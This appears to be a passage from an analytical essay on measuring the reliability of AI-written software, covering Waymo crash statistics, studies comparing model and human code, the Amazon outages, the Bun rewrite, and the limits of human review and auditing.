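Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and would have none about a third of the time. The rule of three gives an upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate of 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

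Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. It counts about three crashes with a serious injury or worse, which suggests that few were fatal, although the count omits crashes for which Waymo could not get a police report. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would rarely have no more than one fatal crash over that distance by luck, but it could plausibly have two or three. Six may also be too high a benchmark, because deaths are probably rarer on slow streets. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

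Small counts can mislead critics as well. Changing Lanes, a newsletter, discusses a report by a Hunter College research programme and the group Open Plans, which concluded that Waymo's rate of serious or fatal crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. One incident accounted for a third of the evidence. If that means three crashes in all, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the drivers' rate, even if the drivers' own rate is known exactly. Comparing Waymo with professional drivers is a good idea, but three crashes would be too few to show whether its rate is higher or lower than theirs.

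### What a revision does to the evidence

Waymo used many versions of its software to drive its 271.3 million miles. The company pools the miles because splitting them would reduce its power to detect a difference, and it points out that much of the driving is recent. More than a third of the miles come from the first half of 2026. But if Waymo replaced its software once a month, each version would drive only about 17 million miles. Even if a version had no fatal crashes in that month, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be eight times the human rate.

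Strictly speaking, a revised program is a new program with no track record. This would be a bigger problem for the benefits agency than for Waymo if AI revised the agency's code every week. Each version would decide about 19,000 claims before it was replaced, so even a week without errors could show only that grave errors were rarer than about 1 in 6,400 claims.

Pooled evidence does give some information about the process that produces the versions. Teoh and colleagues compared the 68% reduction in crashes they found with earlier findings of 64% and 55%, and concluded that Waymo was maintaining its level of safety as it changed its technology and expanded. The comparison supports that conclusion for typical revisions, but only weakly for the worst one. If the agency goes a year and 52 updates without a disastrous one, the chance that the next update is disastrous could still be nearly 6%.

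The agency can preserve much more of its evidence by running each new version on last year's million claims and comparing the answers with the old version's. If all the answers match, the rule of three implies that the two versions disagree on fewer than 3 in a million claims. The new version's error rate can then be at most 3 in a million higher than the old one's, as long as next year's claims resemble last year's. If 500 answers differ, staff need to examine only those 500. This replay would catch a new fault affecting claimants born on a leap day, but not one triggered by the current date, unless someone thought to change the computer's clock.

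Recorded traffic is harder to use for testing a driving program, because other drivers would have reacted differently to a different manoeuvre. Developers use simulation instead. *TeraSim* (2025) describes simulated traffic in which Autoware Universe, a driving program, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The experiment took 936 hours, far less time than road tests of a good driver would need. The researchers gave the program perfect information about its surroundings, so the figure leaves out errors of perception. The accuracy of any such estimate also depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

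### Prior knowledge, staged release and near misses

An agency usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian statistics can count that knowledge as evidence. Suppose that its engineers' earlier experience is worth *m* clean claims. After *n* more, the upper bound is 3/(*m* + *n*) instead of 3/*n*. If similar systems justify a credit of 200,000 claims, the agency needs only 100,000 new clean claims to bring the bound down to 1 in 100,000. The danger is that the credit can replace nearly all of the testing. Someone who runs software for 100,000 hours and claims a failure rate below one in a billion hours has supplied 0.003% of the required evidence by testing and assumed the rest.

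A clean record alone supports only modest predictions. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another *t* hours without one.

Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, wrote that nobody could soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into operation. Some of the evidence must then come from real use, and a staged release limits the harm done while collecting it. After *n* claims without a grave error, the rule of three implies that the next *n* should contain no more than about three grave errors on average. If the first 10,000 claims contained no grave errors, the agency could therefore keep doubling the running total for as long as none appeared. Seven doublings would take it past a million. But if the agency had to restart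 the count after every weekly revision, it would decide only about 19,000 claims with each version, which is short of the 20,000 needed to complete the first doubling.

Counting near misses can reduce the number of claims needed, because near misses are more common than the harm itself. If a clerk intercepts 99% of the machine's false death records before any payment stops, a rate of one grave error reaching a claimant per million claims implies that the machine produces a false record once in 10,000 claims. The agency could then rule out a grave error rate above one in a million after 30,000 claims in which neither the clerk nor a claimant found a false record, instead of 3,000,000. But this works only if the 99% figure is right, and it will be wrong if the clerk tends to miss the same cases as the machine.

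The same doubt arises when people use Waymo's less serious crashes to predict deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers had about 68 crashes with non-fatal injuries for each fatal one, but a machine might have fewer minor crashes and proportionally more severe ones. So far Waymo's figures suggest the opposite, since about 1.6% of its injury crashes involved serious injury or death, compared with 5.7% for human drivers. Part of that gap may come from slight injuries that Waymo has to report but that police never hear about when human drivers crash.

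## Machine-written and human-written software compared

Software has no obvious unit for measuring failure rates, as Waymo has with crashes per mile, and few organisations publish how often their programs fail. Researchers comparing machine-written and human-written code have therefore mostly used static analysis tools to count suspicious patterns in it. These tools scan a program without running it and flag, for example, unused variables or passwords written into the code. They are fast enough to cover hundreds of thousands of functions, the named blocks of code that each do one job.

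### The same task for people and models

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, started with 507,044 Python and Java functions from open-source projects. Each came with its programmer's description, typically a couple of dozen words long. The researchers gave the description and the function's name and inputs to two open models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They added ChatGPT's versions from an existing collection dating from April 2023. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added 280,518 C functions and used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B in place of ChatGPT.

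The table gives the share of functions with at least one alert.

| | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, defect alerts | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Java, defect alerts | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| C, defect alerts | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| Python, security alerts | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, security alerts | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
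| C, security alerts | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

There is no general ranking for ordinary defects, since Qwen2.5-Coder did worst of all in Python and best of all in Java. The security results are more consistent. Every model did worse than people in Python and Java, although Qwen2.5-Coder was only barely worse in Python. In C, however, people's code had the most high-severity alerts (13,565, against 5,941 to 11,491 for the models). Nearly all of the excess came from buffer overflows, where a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for it.

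The models were at a disadvantage because they were given only a short description, while the original programmer knew the rest of the project. Their functions were also first drafts, whereas the human functions came from published projects whose users and maintainers had had time to correct errors. But the models may have been trained on some of the original functions, which would have made their versions more like the human ones.

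Nobody checked whether the functions worked. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, and Improta and colleagues suspect that the models left out error handling and unusual cases. If a model writing for the benefits agency omitted the exception for disabled claimants, its code would be shorter and would probably raise fewer alerts. DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python functions, and an empty function raises no alerts.

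Because the functions differ so much in length, counting defect alerts per function can give the opposite result to counting them per line. ChatGPT's Java code had 0.73 alerts per function, and human-written code had 0.91. Using the average lengths that Improta and colleagues report, that is roughly 81 alerts per thousand lines for ChatGPT and 65 for people.

### Why an alert is not an error

Static analysis tools check code for programming faults, not for compliance with the regulation it implements. A tool would therefore have no reason to flag valid Python that wrongly counts a lodger's rent as income, but it would flag an unused variable in a program that pays every claimant correctly.

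A single rule can also account for much of the count. People's Python code had 429,247 defect alerts, and 202,259 of them came from a rule against using parts of a program that another programmer has marked as internal. Programmers often use these parts on purpose. People's code had 2.3 times as many alerts as ChatGPT's, but 1.3 times as many when that rule is excluded.

Improta and colleagues reply that false alarms should cancel out because the same tool examined every author's code in a given language. That works if the tool is wrong equally often about each author. But people and models write differently, and the rule about internal parts flagged people's code 202,259 times and ChatGPT's about 7,000 times, an exception the researchers acknowledge.

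Some alerts do point to likely errors. The models often wrote functions that didn't use one of their inputs. In Python, this happened about 213,000 times with Qwen2.5-Coder and 112,000 times with DeepSeek-Coder, compared with 27,000 times in people's code. Since the researchers had told the models which inputs each function should accept, an unused input may be one that the function needed. If the agency's code received a claimant's disability status and never used it, an alert about the unused input might be the only visible sign that the exception was missing.

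### A 2026 model on difficult tasks

The models in the table are well behind current ones. To test a newer model, Improta and colleagues collected 27,346 tasks on which at least two of the older models had each triggered three or more alerts, with at least one type of alert in common. They then gave 600 of these tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. It had one attempt at each task and no special instructions.

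Claude's functions were nearly as long as people's in Python and Java and about four-fifths as long in C. They had 933 defect alerts, compared with 947 for people's. However, 30.2% of Claude's functions had a security alert, compared with 22.7% of people's. The gap was widest in Python, at 28.0% against 15.5%, and Python was the only language in which Claude's functions had significantly more high-severity alerts (15 functions out of 200, against 3).

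Older models had done badly on all of these tasks, whether or not people had. A model with the same habits would therefore start at a disadvantage. Claude seems to share some of those habits, since on 62.8% of the tasks its code triggered an alert of the type that the older models had in common. It is mildly encouraging that Claude still matched people on ordinary defects. By the same reasoning, the security gap might be smaller on everyday tasks, but nobody has measured it there.

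One model's results are a poor guide to another's, even when both come from the same company. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 programming tasks, each prone to a particular security weakness. Opus 4.8 averaged 0.82 alerts per task and Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.03. The newer Sonnet 5 averaged more alerts (1.44) than Sonnet 4.6 (1.09). Surikov did not test people, so the figures compare the models only with one another.

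### Code that people chose to keep

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, studied AI-written code that programmers had added to their projects. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for comments crediting an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT", in code published up to the end of 2025. They identified the function or file each comment referred to and paired 44,326 of these functions and files with older code from the same project. The older code was in the same language, was usually of similar length, and predated the project's first known use of AI.

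The AI-written code had 10.04 alerts per thousand lines, 26% fewer than the 13.56 in the human code. But about 70% of that difference came from two types of alert for code that has no effect, such as a value the program stores and never uses. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 per thousand lines for the AI code and 0.52 for the human code.

The two research groups disagree about individual languages. For the most serious alerts, Mao and colleagues found AI-written code better than human code in Python and Java but worse in C. Improta and colleagues found the opposite in all three. The groups used different analysis tools and mostly different models, so neither result is a good basis for choosing a programming language.

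The two studies also examined code at different stages. Improta and colleagues examined code as models produced it, while Mao and colleagues examined code that programmers had kept, often after correcting it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 functions a model writes are defective, and that programmers spot and discard 15 of those. Of the 85 functions they keep, 5 are defective, so the defect rate falls from 20% to about 6%. The lower rate reflects the programmers' checking as well as the model's output. If the benefits agency let AI revise its code with hardly anyone reading it, the higher rate would be the better guide.

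Nobody can be certain which code AI wrote. Mao and colleagues checked 100 of the functions they had attributed to AI and judged 87 of the attributions correct. If the other 13 were human code with the usual number of alerts, AI's true rate would be about 9.5 alerts per thousand lines instead of 10.04. A more serious problem is that programmers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be more careful than those who paste in its code without saying so.

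Later changes to the code also weigh against AI's apparent advantage. In the first week, programmers changed the two kinds of code about equally often. Over 30 and 90 days they changed the AI-written code more, and they were slightly more likely to label a later change to it as a fix. A small part of the code accounted for most of this. Mao and colleagues conclude that AI moves some of the work from writing code to maintaining it. That may be right, but they took their human examples from periods when a project's size was stable, and programmers probably make fewer changes in such periods whoever wrote the code.

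Changes that involved AI were also smaller, and programmers made fewer of them in the month before a release. AI may therefore have been given easier or less risky work, much as Tesla's driving features are used mainly on motorways. Matching by length and project does not correct for this.

### Company records and vendors' claims

A company's own defect records are closer to actual failures than alerts are. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, analysed the development logs of a large Chinese car maker that had adopted an AI coding assistant. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in defects among adopters of a tool with the change among non-adopters over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a tighter company-wide deadline.

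Adopting the assistant did not significantly reduce the number of defects for a given amount of code, but the defects were more severe. Defects were more frequent when programmers asked the assistant questions in a chat and less frequent when they let it complete lines they had begun, but they were more severe in both cases.

Programmers may turn to the chat when they are stuck on something hard, so the difficulty of the work could explain the worse results. For code completion, average severity can rise even when the number of severe defects does not. If a team used to make 100 defects, 10 of them severe, and the assistant prevents 40 of the minor ones, the severe share rises from 10% to 17% even though the team is better off. This cannot fully explain the company-wide result, because the number of defects there did not clearly fall.

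CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, published the widely quoted claim that AI code "creates 1.7x more problems" (*Our new report*, 2025). It compared 320 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) that showed signs of AI authorship with 150 that did not, and found an average of 10.83 issues per pull request in the first group and 6.45 in the second.

The company assumed that people had written every pull request that showed no sign of AI, which it admits it could not confirm. More importantly, it counted issues per pull request instead of per line. If the AI pull requests were 1.7 times as long, they would have no more issues per line than the human ones. The total also includes naming and formatting issues, where AI did particularly badly, but AI pull requests had 75% more logic and correctness issues too, so trivial complaints do not account for the whole difference. Reviewers may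 also have caught many of the issues before anyone used the code, since a pull request is a proposed change.

The other figure is from New Relic, which sells software for monitoring programs in use. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that New Relic's study found AI-generated code introduces nearly twice as many critical problems in operation as human code that colleagues have reviewed. The managers surveyed nevertheless rated AI code higher in quality than their own staff's. New Relic, which has a commercial interest in this explanation, interprets the two findings to mean that AI code reads well but fails later.

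The article doesn't explain how anyone counted the problems, or whether the figure is adjusted for how much code AI wrote. It says AI now writes most of the code at most American technology companies. If AI wrote two-thirds of a company's code and people wrote the rest, AI's code would cause twice as many problems even if the two were equally reliable.

### The Amazon outages

Amazon's online shop had several serious outages in early March 2026. One lasted six hours and, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, blocked checkout, account access and prices for millions of customers. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon blamed it on a faulty code release, but that doesn't establish whether a person or a machine wrote the code.

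Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, quotes a briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, for a meeting of Amazon engineers about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document for the meeting originally named such changes as a factor, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI tools and that AI had written none of the code responsible. It said that in that incident an engineer had followed bad advice from an AI agent, which had relied on an outdated internal wiki.

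The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, treats poorly reviewed AI code as the established cause. A researcher who counted such entries would record several failures of AI-written code where Amazon admits to none. Amazon has an obvious interest in its own version, which outsiders cannot check. Futurism reports that Amazon did start requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. This suggests that its managers took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often AI-written code fails.

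Even if Amazon's version is complete, it shows a gap in the studies that sort code by author. If an engineer follows an AI's bad advice and writes the faulty line by hand, those studies would attribute the defect to people. The outages also don't give an error rate for changes made with or without AI. To calculate those rates, Amazon would have to publish how many changes of each kind it made and how many of each led to an outage.

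### The port of Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger piece of machine-written software. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. For much of the work he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

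The Zig version had 535,496 lines, slightly more than the invented benefits system. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite it. Sumner spent about three hours preparing with Claude before it wrote any code. The process also included trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers tried to find faults (Willison, 2026).

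Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code started up 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that it was using the new version. Willison wrote on 19 July that, outside Claude Code, Bun's developers had so far released the Rust version only as a test version.

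This is evidence that AI can produce a large program that works. If the program had crashed constantly, Claude Code's users would have noticed. But they might not notice a defect that affects only unusual inputs, and Claude Code probably uses only some of Bun's features, which include a package manager and a test runner. A comparison of the two versions would require Bun's developers to publish crashes per hour of use for both, and to list the defects found since the switch, separating those the translation introduced from those already in the Zig code.

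The human-written code may have been a weak baseline. Sumner wanted the new version because he was tired of worrying about crashes, and he accepts that other Zig programmers did not have the bugs his team had. Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Sumner, in his early days with the language, took on problems he was not yet equipped to solve. Rust also prevents many memory errors that Zig allows, so if the new version crashes less often, part of the improvement is due to the language and would have occurred whether a person or a machine did the translation.

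Translating a program is also unusually well suited to AI, because the old program shows what the new one should do in every case. The benefits agency would have this advantage if it asked AI to translate its twenty-year-old software, but not if it asked for a new system based on the regulation alone.

### Current models, and a trial that would settle the question

Of these comparisons, only the 600-task test used a model from 2026. It suggests that a current model makes about as many routine defects as people do, but leaves more security weaknesses in Python code than people do when nobody asks it to take care. The car maker's records give some reason to worry about severe defects, but they concern an assistant that helped programmers, not a system that AI mostly wrote.

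None of this confirms or rules out the fourfold advantage of the invented agency's system, because two programs with the same number of alerts could differ fourfold in how many claims they decide wrongly. The agency would learn more about its system by checking a few hundred decisions than from all the alert counts.

A randomised trial could answer the general question. The agency could take a long list of planned changes to its software, such as a new income limit or an extra exception for carers, and randomly assign each one to AI or to its programmers. This would spread the hard tasks evenly between the two sides. The programmers should use their usual tools, including AI suggestions. Both sides' code should go through the same tests and review before release.

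The agency would then count failures in use for a year. It would define a failure in advance as a wrong decision that investigators trace to a particular change, and the investigators should not know whether AI or a programmer wrote it. The results would include tasks that AI or the programmers failed to finish, because otherwise a model could improve its score by returning nothing. The agency should also record how many claims each failure affected and how badly.

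It is hard to get enough tasks before the model is out of date. If 4% of the programmers' changes and 1% of the AI's led to a failure, the formula for comparing two rates would require about 420 changes from each. At 100 changes a week, the agency could assign them all in a little over eight weeks. If the rates were 4% and 3%, it would need about 5,300 from each, which would take two years, and the supplier would almost certainly have replaced the model by then. Pooling the results of successive models would leave the latest model's failure rate uncertain, as it does with versions of Waymo's software.

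## Auditing by reading, and who is able to do it

A person reading a program can check whether it applies the right rules, which static analysis tools cannot do. Suppose an auditor opens the part of the invented benefits system that calculates household income. (The agency's figures in this section are also invented.) She first has to work out that one block of code adds up wages, another adds pensions, and a third adds money received from other people in the home. Then she traces the case of a claimant who earns £150 a week and has a lodger who pays £80. The code calculates an income of £230, but the regulation ignores lodgers' rent, so the correct figure is £150.

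She also looks for what is missing. The regulation exempts disabled claimants from one of the income limits, but the code never mentions disability. Omissions like this are probably the hardest errors to find, because there is no faulty line to notice. She will catch this one only if she checks the code against the regulation clause by clause. All of this work goes faster if she can ask somebody why the code was written the way it was.

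### What a program's authors know

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the answers to such questions were the main product of programming. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers build an understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do a thing and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the world and why it is written that way. They can also see how to meet a new demand without damaging the program's structure.

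Naur's evidence was two cases that he had seen or heard about from people involved. In one, a group of programmers wanted to extend another group's compiler to a slightly larger language. They had the annotated code, full documentation and access to the original group. Even so, in several major instances they proposed patches that didn't use facilities the documentation discussed at length. The original group spotted the problem instantly and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

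The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for years and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. They could not think of any further documentation that would help. Customers' programmers, who had the documentation, regularly ran into difficulties that the first group cleared up easily.

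Two anecdotes are weak evidence for a general claim, and Naur himself complained that advocates of programming methods had not tested them with controlled experiments. But a machine-generated system may lack what his account says a program needs, a team that has its theory. He said that a program dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By that definition, the agency's system has been dead from the start, at least as far as people are concerned, though it may still get only 1% of claims wrong.

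The AI that wrote the code might have the theory instead. Language models learn from examples, so Naur's belief that nobody could write a theory down as rules is a poor argument against this. His reason was that a theory depends on recognising similarities that no list of criteria captures. A more practical difficulty is that the supplier may have replaced the model by the time an auditor asks about the code. The new model would have to work out the reasons from the code and whatever records survive, much as the auditor would.

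An auditor needs only part of the theory. Others can work out how to extend the program well, and she can learn much of what the code should do from the regulation. But she loses the justification for choices that the regulation doesn't settle. Suppose the code ignores savings interest below £2 a week. If a programmer had put that in, the auditor could learn that a manager had approved it because collecting the evidence cost more than it saved. If AI put it in and nobody kept the request, she can't tell whether the threshold is a policy or an accident, so she has to investigate it, and every choice like it, as a possible defect.

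### The time it takes to read 500,000 lines

If an auditor can do this work at 200 to 400 lines an hour, reading the agency's 500,000 lines once will take 1,250 to 2,500 hours, or about 62 to 125 weeks if she can concentrate for 20 hours a week. Ten auditors could finish in 6 to 12 weeks, but each would know only a tenth of the program. If one part of the code leaves out a lodger's rent and a distant part subtracts it again, the program will pay the wrong amount. Each part looks reasonable by itself, so two careful auditors could each approve the part they read and miss the error.

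At £100 an hour, one reading costs £125,000 to £250,000, or 13p to 25p for each claim the agency decides in a year. An agency that pays out on a million claims could afford that.

Revision is a bigger problem. If AI rewrites 5% of the lines every week, the agency has 25,000 new lines to read each week, which takes 63 to 125 hours and would occupy three to six auditors permanently. A single auditor would need 62 weeks to read the original lines even at the faster rate, and if the changes fell at random, only about 4% of those lines would be left by then (0.95 to the power of 62). Reading only the new lines is not always enough either, because a change in one place can alter what an untouched line does.

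Even the permanent team would cost only 33p to 65p a claim. The agency is therefore more likely to run short of people who can do the reading, and still pay attention in their third year, than of money.

### What happened to review at one company

One company has already faced a milder version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study uses records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests each, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. AI does not account for all of that increase. The study's main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting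 AI and adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

The firm's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests had tripled. If the first figures describe the period before that growth, the number of pull requests that only the author looked at rose about ninefold. The number that received a written comment rose by roughly two-thirds. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing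 wrong, or may not have read it at all.

The volume of code makes the second explanation plausible. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. A colleague reading 200 to 400 lines an hour would have needed 13 to 26 hours a month to read one developer's changes in early 2025, and 31 to 63 hours in April 2026.

Human attention became scarcer for all code, but reviewers scrutinised AI-written code at least as closely as people's. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the June announcement, they drew about 9% more comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

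Despite all this, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes declined slightly. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that reverts miss many defects and that a growing number of pull requests dilutes the share. The decline therefore doesn't show that the missing reviews had no effect.

The revert rate can also stay the same while more defects go unnoticed, because someone has to notice a defect before reverting it, and the people most likely to notice are those who know the code. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 changes are defective. At first, reviewers catch 25 of these, and colleagues later notice and revert 10 of the 25 that get through, leaving 15 undetected. Once reviewers are overloaded, they catch only 10, so 40 get through. If colleagues now know the code less well and notice only a quarter of those, they again revert 10.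 The revert rate is still about 1%, but the number of undetected defects has doubled to 30.

Other records from the firm do not settle the matter. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with heavy AI use, while pull requests in general grew 1.8-fold, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. After merging AI-written code, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were just busier. Human review may also never have prevented many reverts at this firm, in which case losing some of it would not show up in the revert rate.

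The pattern in open-source software is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request in projects run by AI developers and other organisations. The rate stayed near 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for the rest. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among those the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from who they are.

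*On Autopilot* (2026) reports that, in the projects it covers, 67.5% of the pull requests people made with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Most of the pull requests made with AI closed without an explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The researchers found the reverse for work done without AI.

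### Whether there will be competent readers

Psychologists worried about the supply of competent supervisors long before AI wrote code. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer does the routine work and a person takes over when it fails. That person needs to know the process thoroughly, but people gain such knowledge by using it and seeing whether it worked, and lose it when they stop. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later operators would never have had those skills.

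She thought that just watching the machine was no easier. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A caseworker who checks the benefits system's decisions would see 99 correct ones for every wrong one and, like the operators, might sign each one without noticing what it says.

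Bainbridge observed that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge its decisions. She called this an impossible task. It is more feasible at the benefits agency, because an auditor can check decisions against the regulation without being a better decision-maker than the machine. Unlike a pilot, an auditor of code also has time to stop and run a test. But the auditor still needs to know how to read code, which people have mostly learned by writing it.

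Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help interferes with that learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the work, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. This is a fairly large difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

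The gap was widest on questions about debugging, where programmers had to find and diagnose errors. The researchers suggest this is because people without AI had made more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had learned by fixing them. The gap was smallest on questions about reading code, which matters for auditing. However, the researchers had not planned this breakdown, and with 26 people in each group it is only suggestive.

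How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. In three of them, people asked conceptual questions or asked the assistant to explain its code, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. Those who handed over the writing or the debugging averaged 24% to 39%. Each pattern had only two to seven people, and because they chose how to use the assistant, the better scorers may just have been more curious. At some point 21 of the 25 AI users asked for an explanation, so asking once was not enough to score well.

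The study is a weak basis for predictions about careers. It lasted about an hour, and the participants received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn the library. Over half had at least seven years' experience, so they were not novices in general. In *How does AI impact skill formation*, Goedecke questioned whether the study proves, as people believed, that AI makes its users slower and dumber. It doesn't, because it measured what people learned about one new tool, not whether they lost skills they already had. The researchers argue that today's coding agents would interfere with learning more than a chat assistant because they leave the programmer less to do, which seems likely, though they did not test it.

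The best-known evidence on the loss of an existing skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, covering 1,443 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The medical education site HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

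The study was observational, and anything else that changed at the centres between the two periods could have contributed. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they still urged caution. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill in. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune's Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance might be part of the cause. If doctors had got used to waiting for the software to flag a growth, they might recover quickly once they knew the software was off. The evidence is also mixed. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal.

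Patients may still be better off, because numerous trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI's help, according to the science news service Scimex. The tool could therefore reduce errors while making the doctors who use it worse at working, or checking, without it.

Researchers call it "over-reliance" when a person follows a machine's wrong answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported experimental evidence in 2021 that "cognitive forcing" can reduce it, such as by making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The benefits agency could do the same by having staff decide a sample of claims before seeing the system's decisions.

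The rule against using AI might be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, about 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did, despite explicit warnings. These were crowd workers with little at stake, but an auditor with 2,500 hours of reading to do would have a stronger motive to let an AI do it.

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested giving them a short period of manual control in every shift, or time on a simulator if that was impractical. The agency could likewise have its programmers write one change in ten by hand. She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little experience from ordinary work. An agency that bought the system to save on staff may find that hard to accept.

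### Does anyone understand large human-made systems?

People do not fully understand large human-made systems either, and the benefits agency's twenty-year-old program may be an example. If its programmers have all left, the program is dead in Naur's sense, just as AI-written software is, and an auditor who asked why it ignores small amounts of interest would get no answer. In that case the agency has already lost its programmers' knowledge, so preserving that knowledge is not a reason to choose the old program over a machine-generated one.

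The reply is weaker for a human-made system that still has its team. No one person may understand the whole system, but someone on the team understands each of most parts, and an auditor can find that person. In Naur's second case, a small group could explain a 200,000-line system to everyone else. Old programs also tend to change slowly, so their maintainers can learn a lot over the years, even if Naur was right that they never recover the original theory. When AI rewrites 5% of the code every week, what maintainers learn goes out of date.

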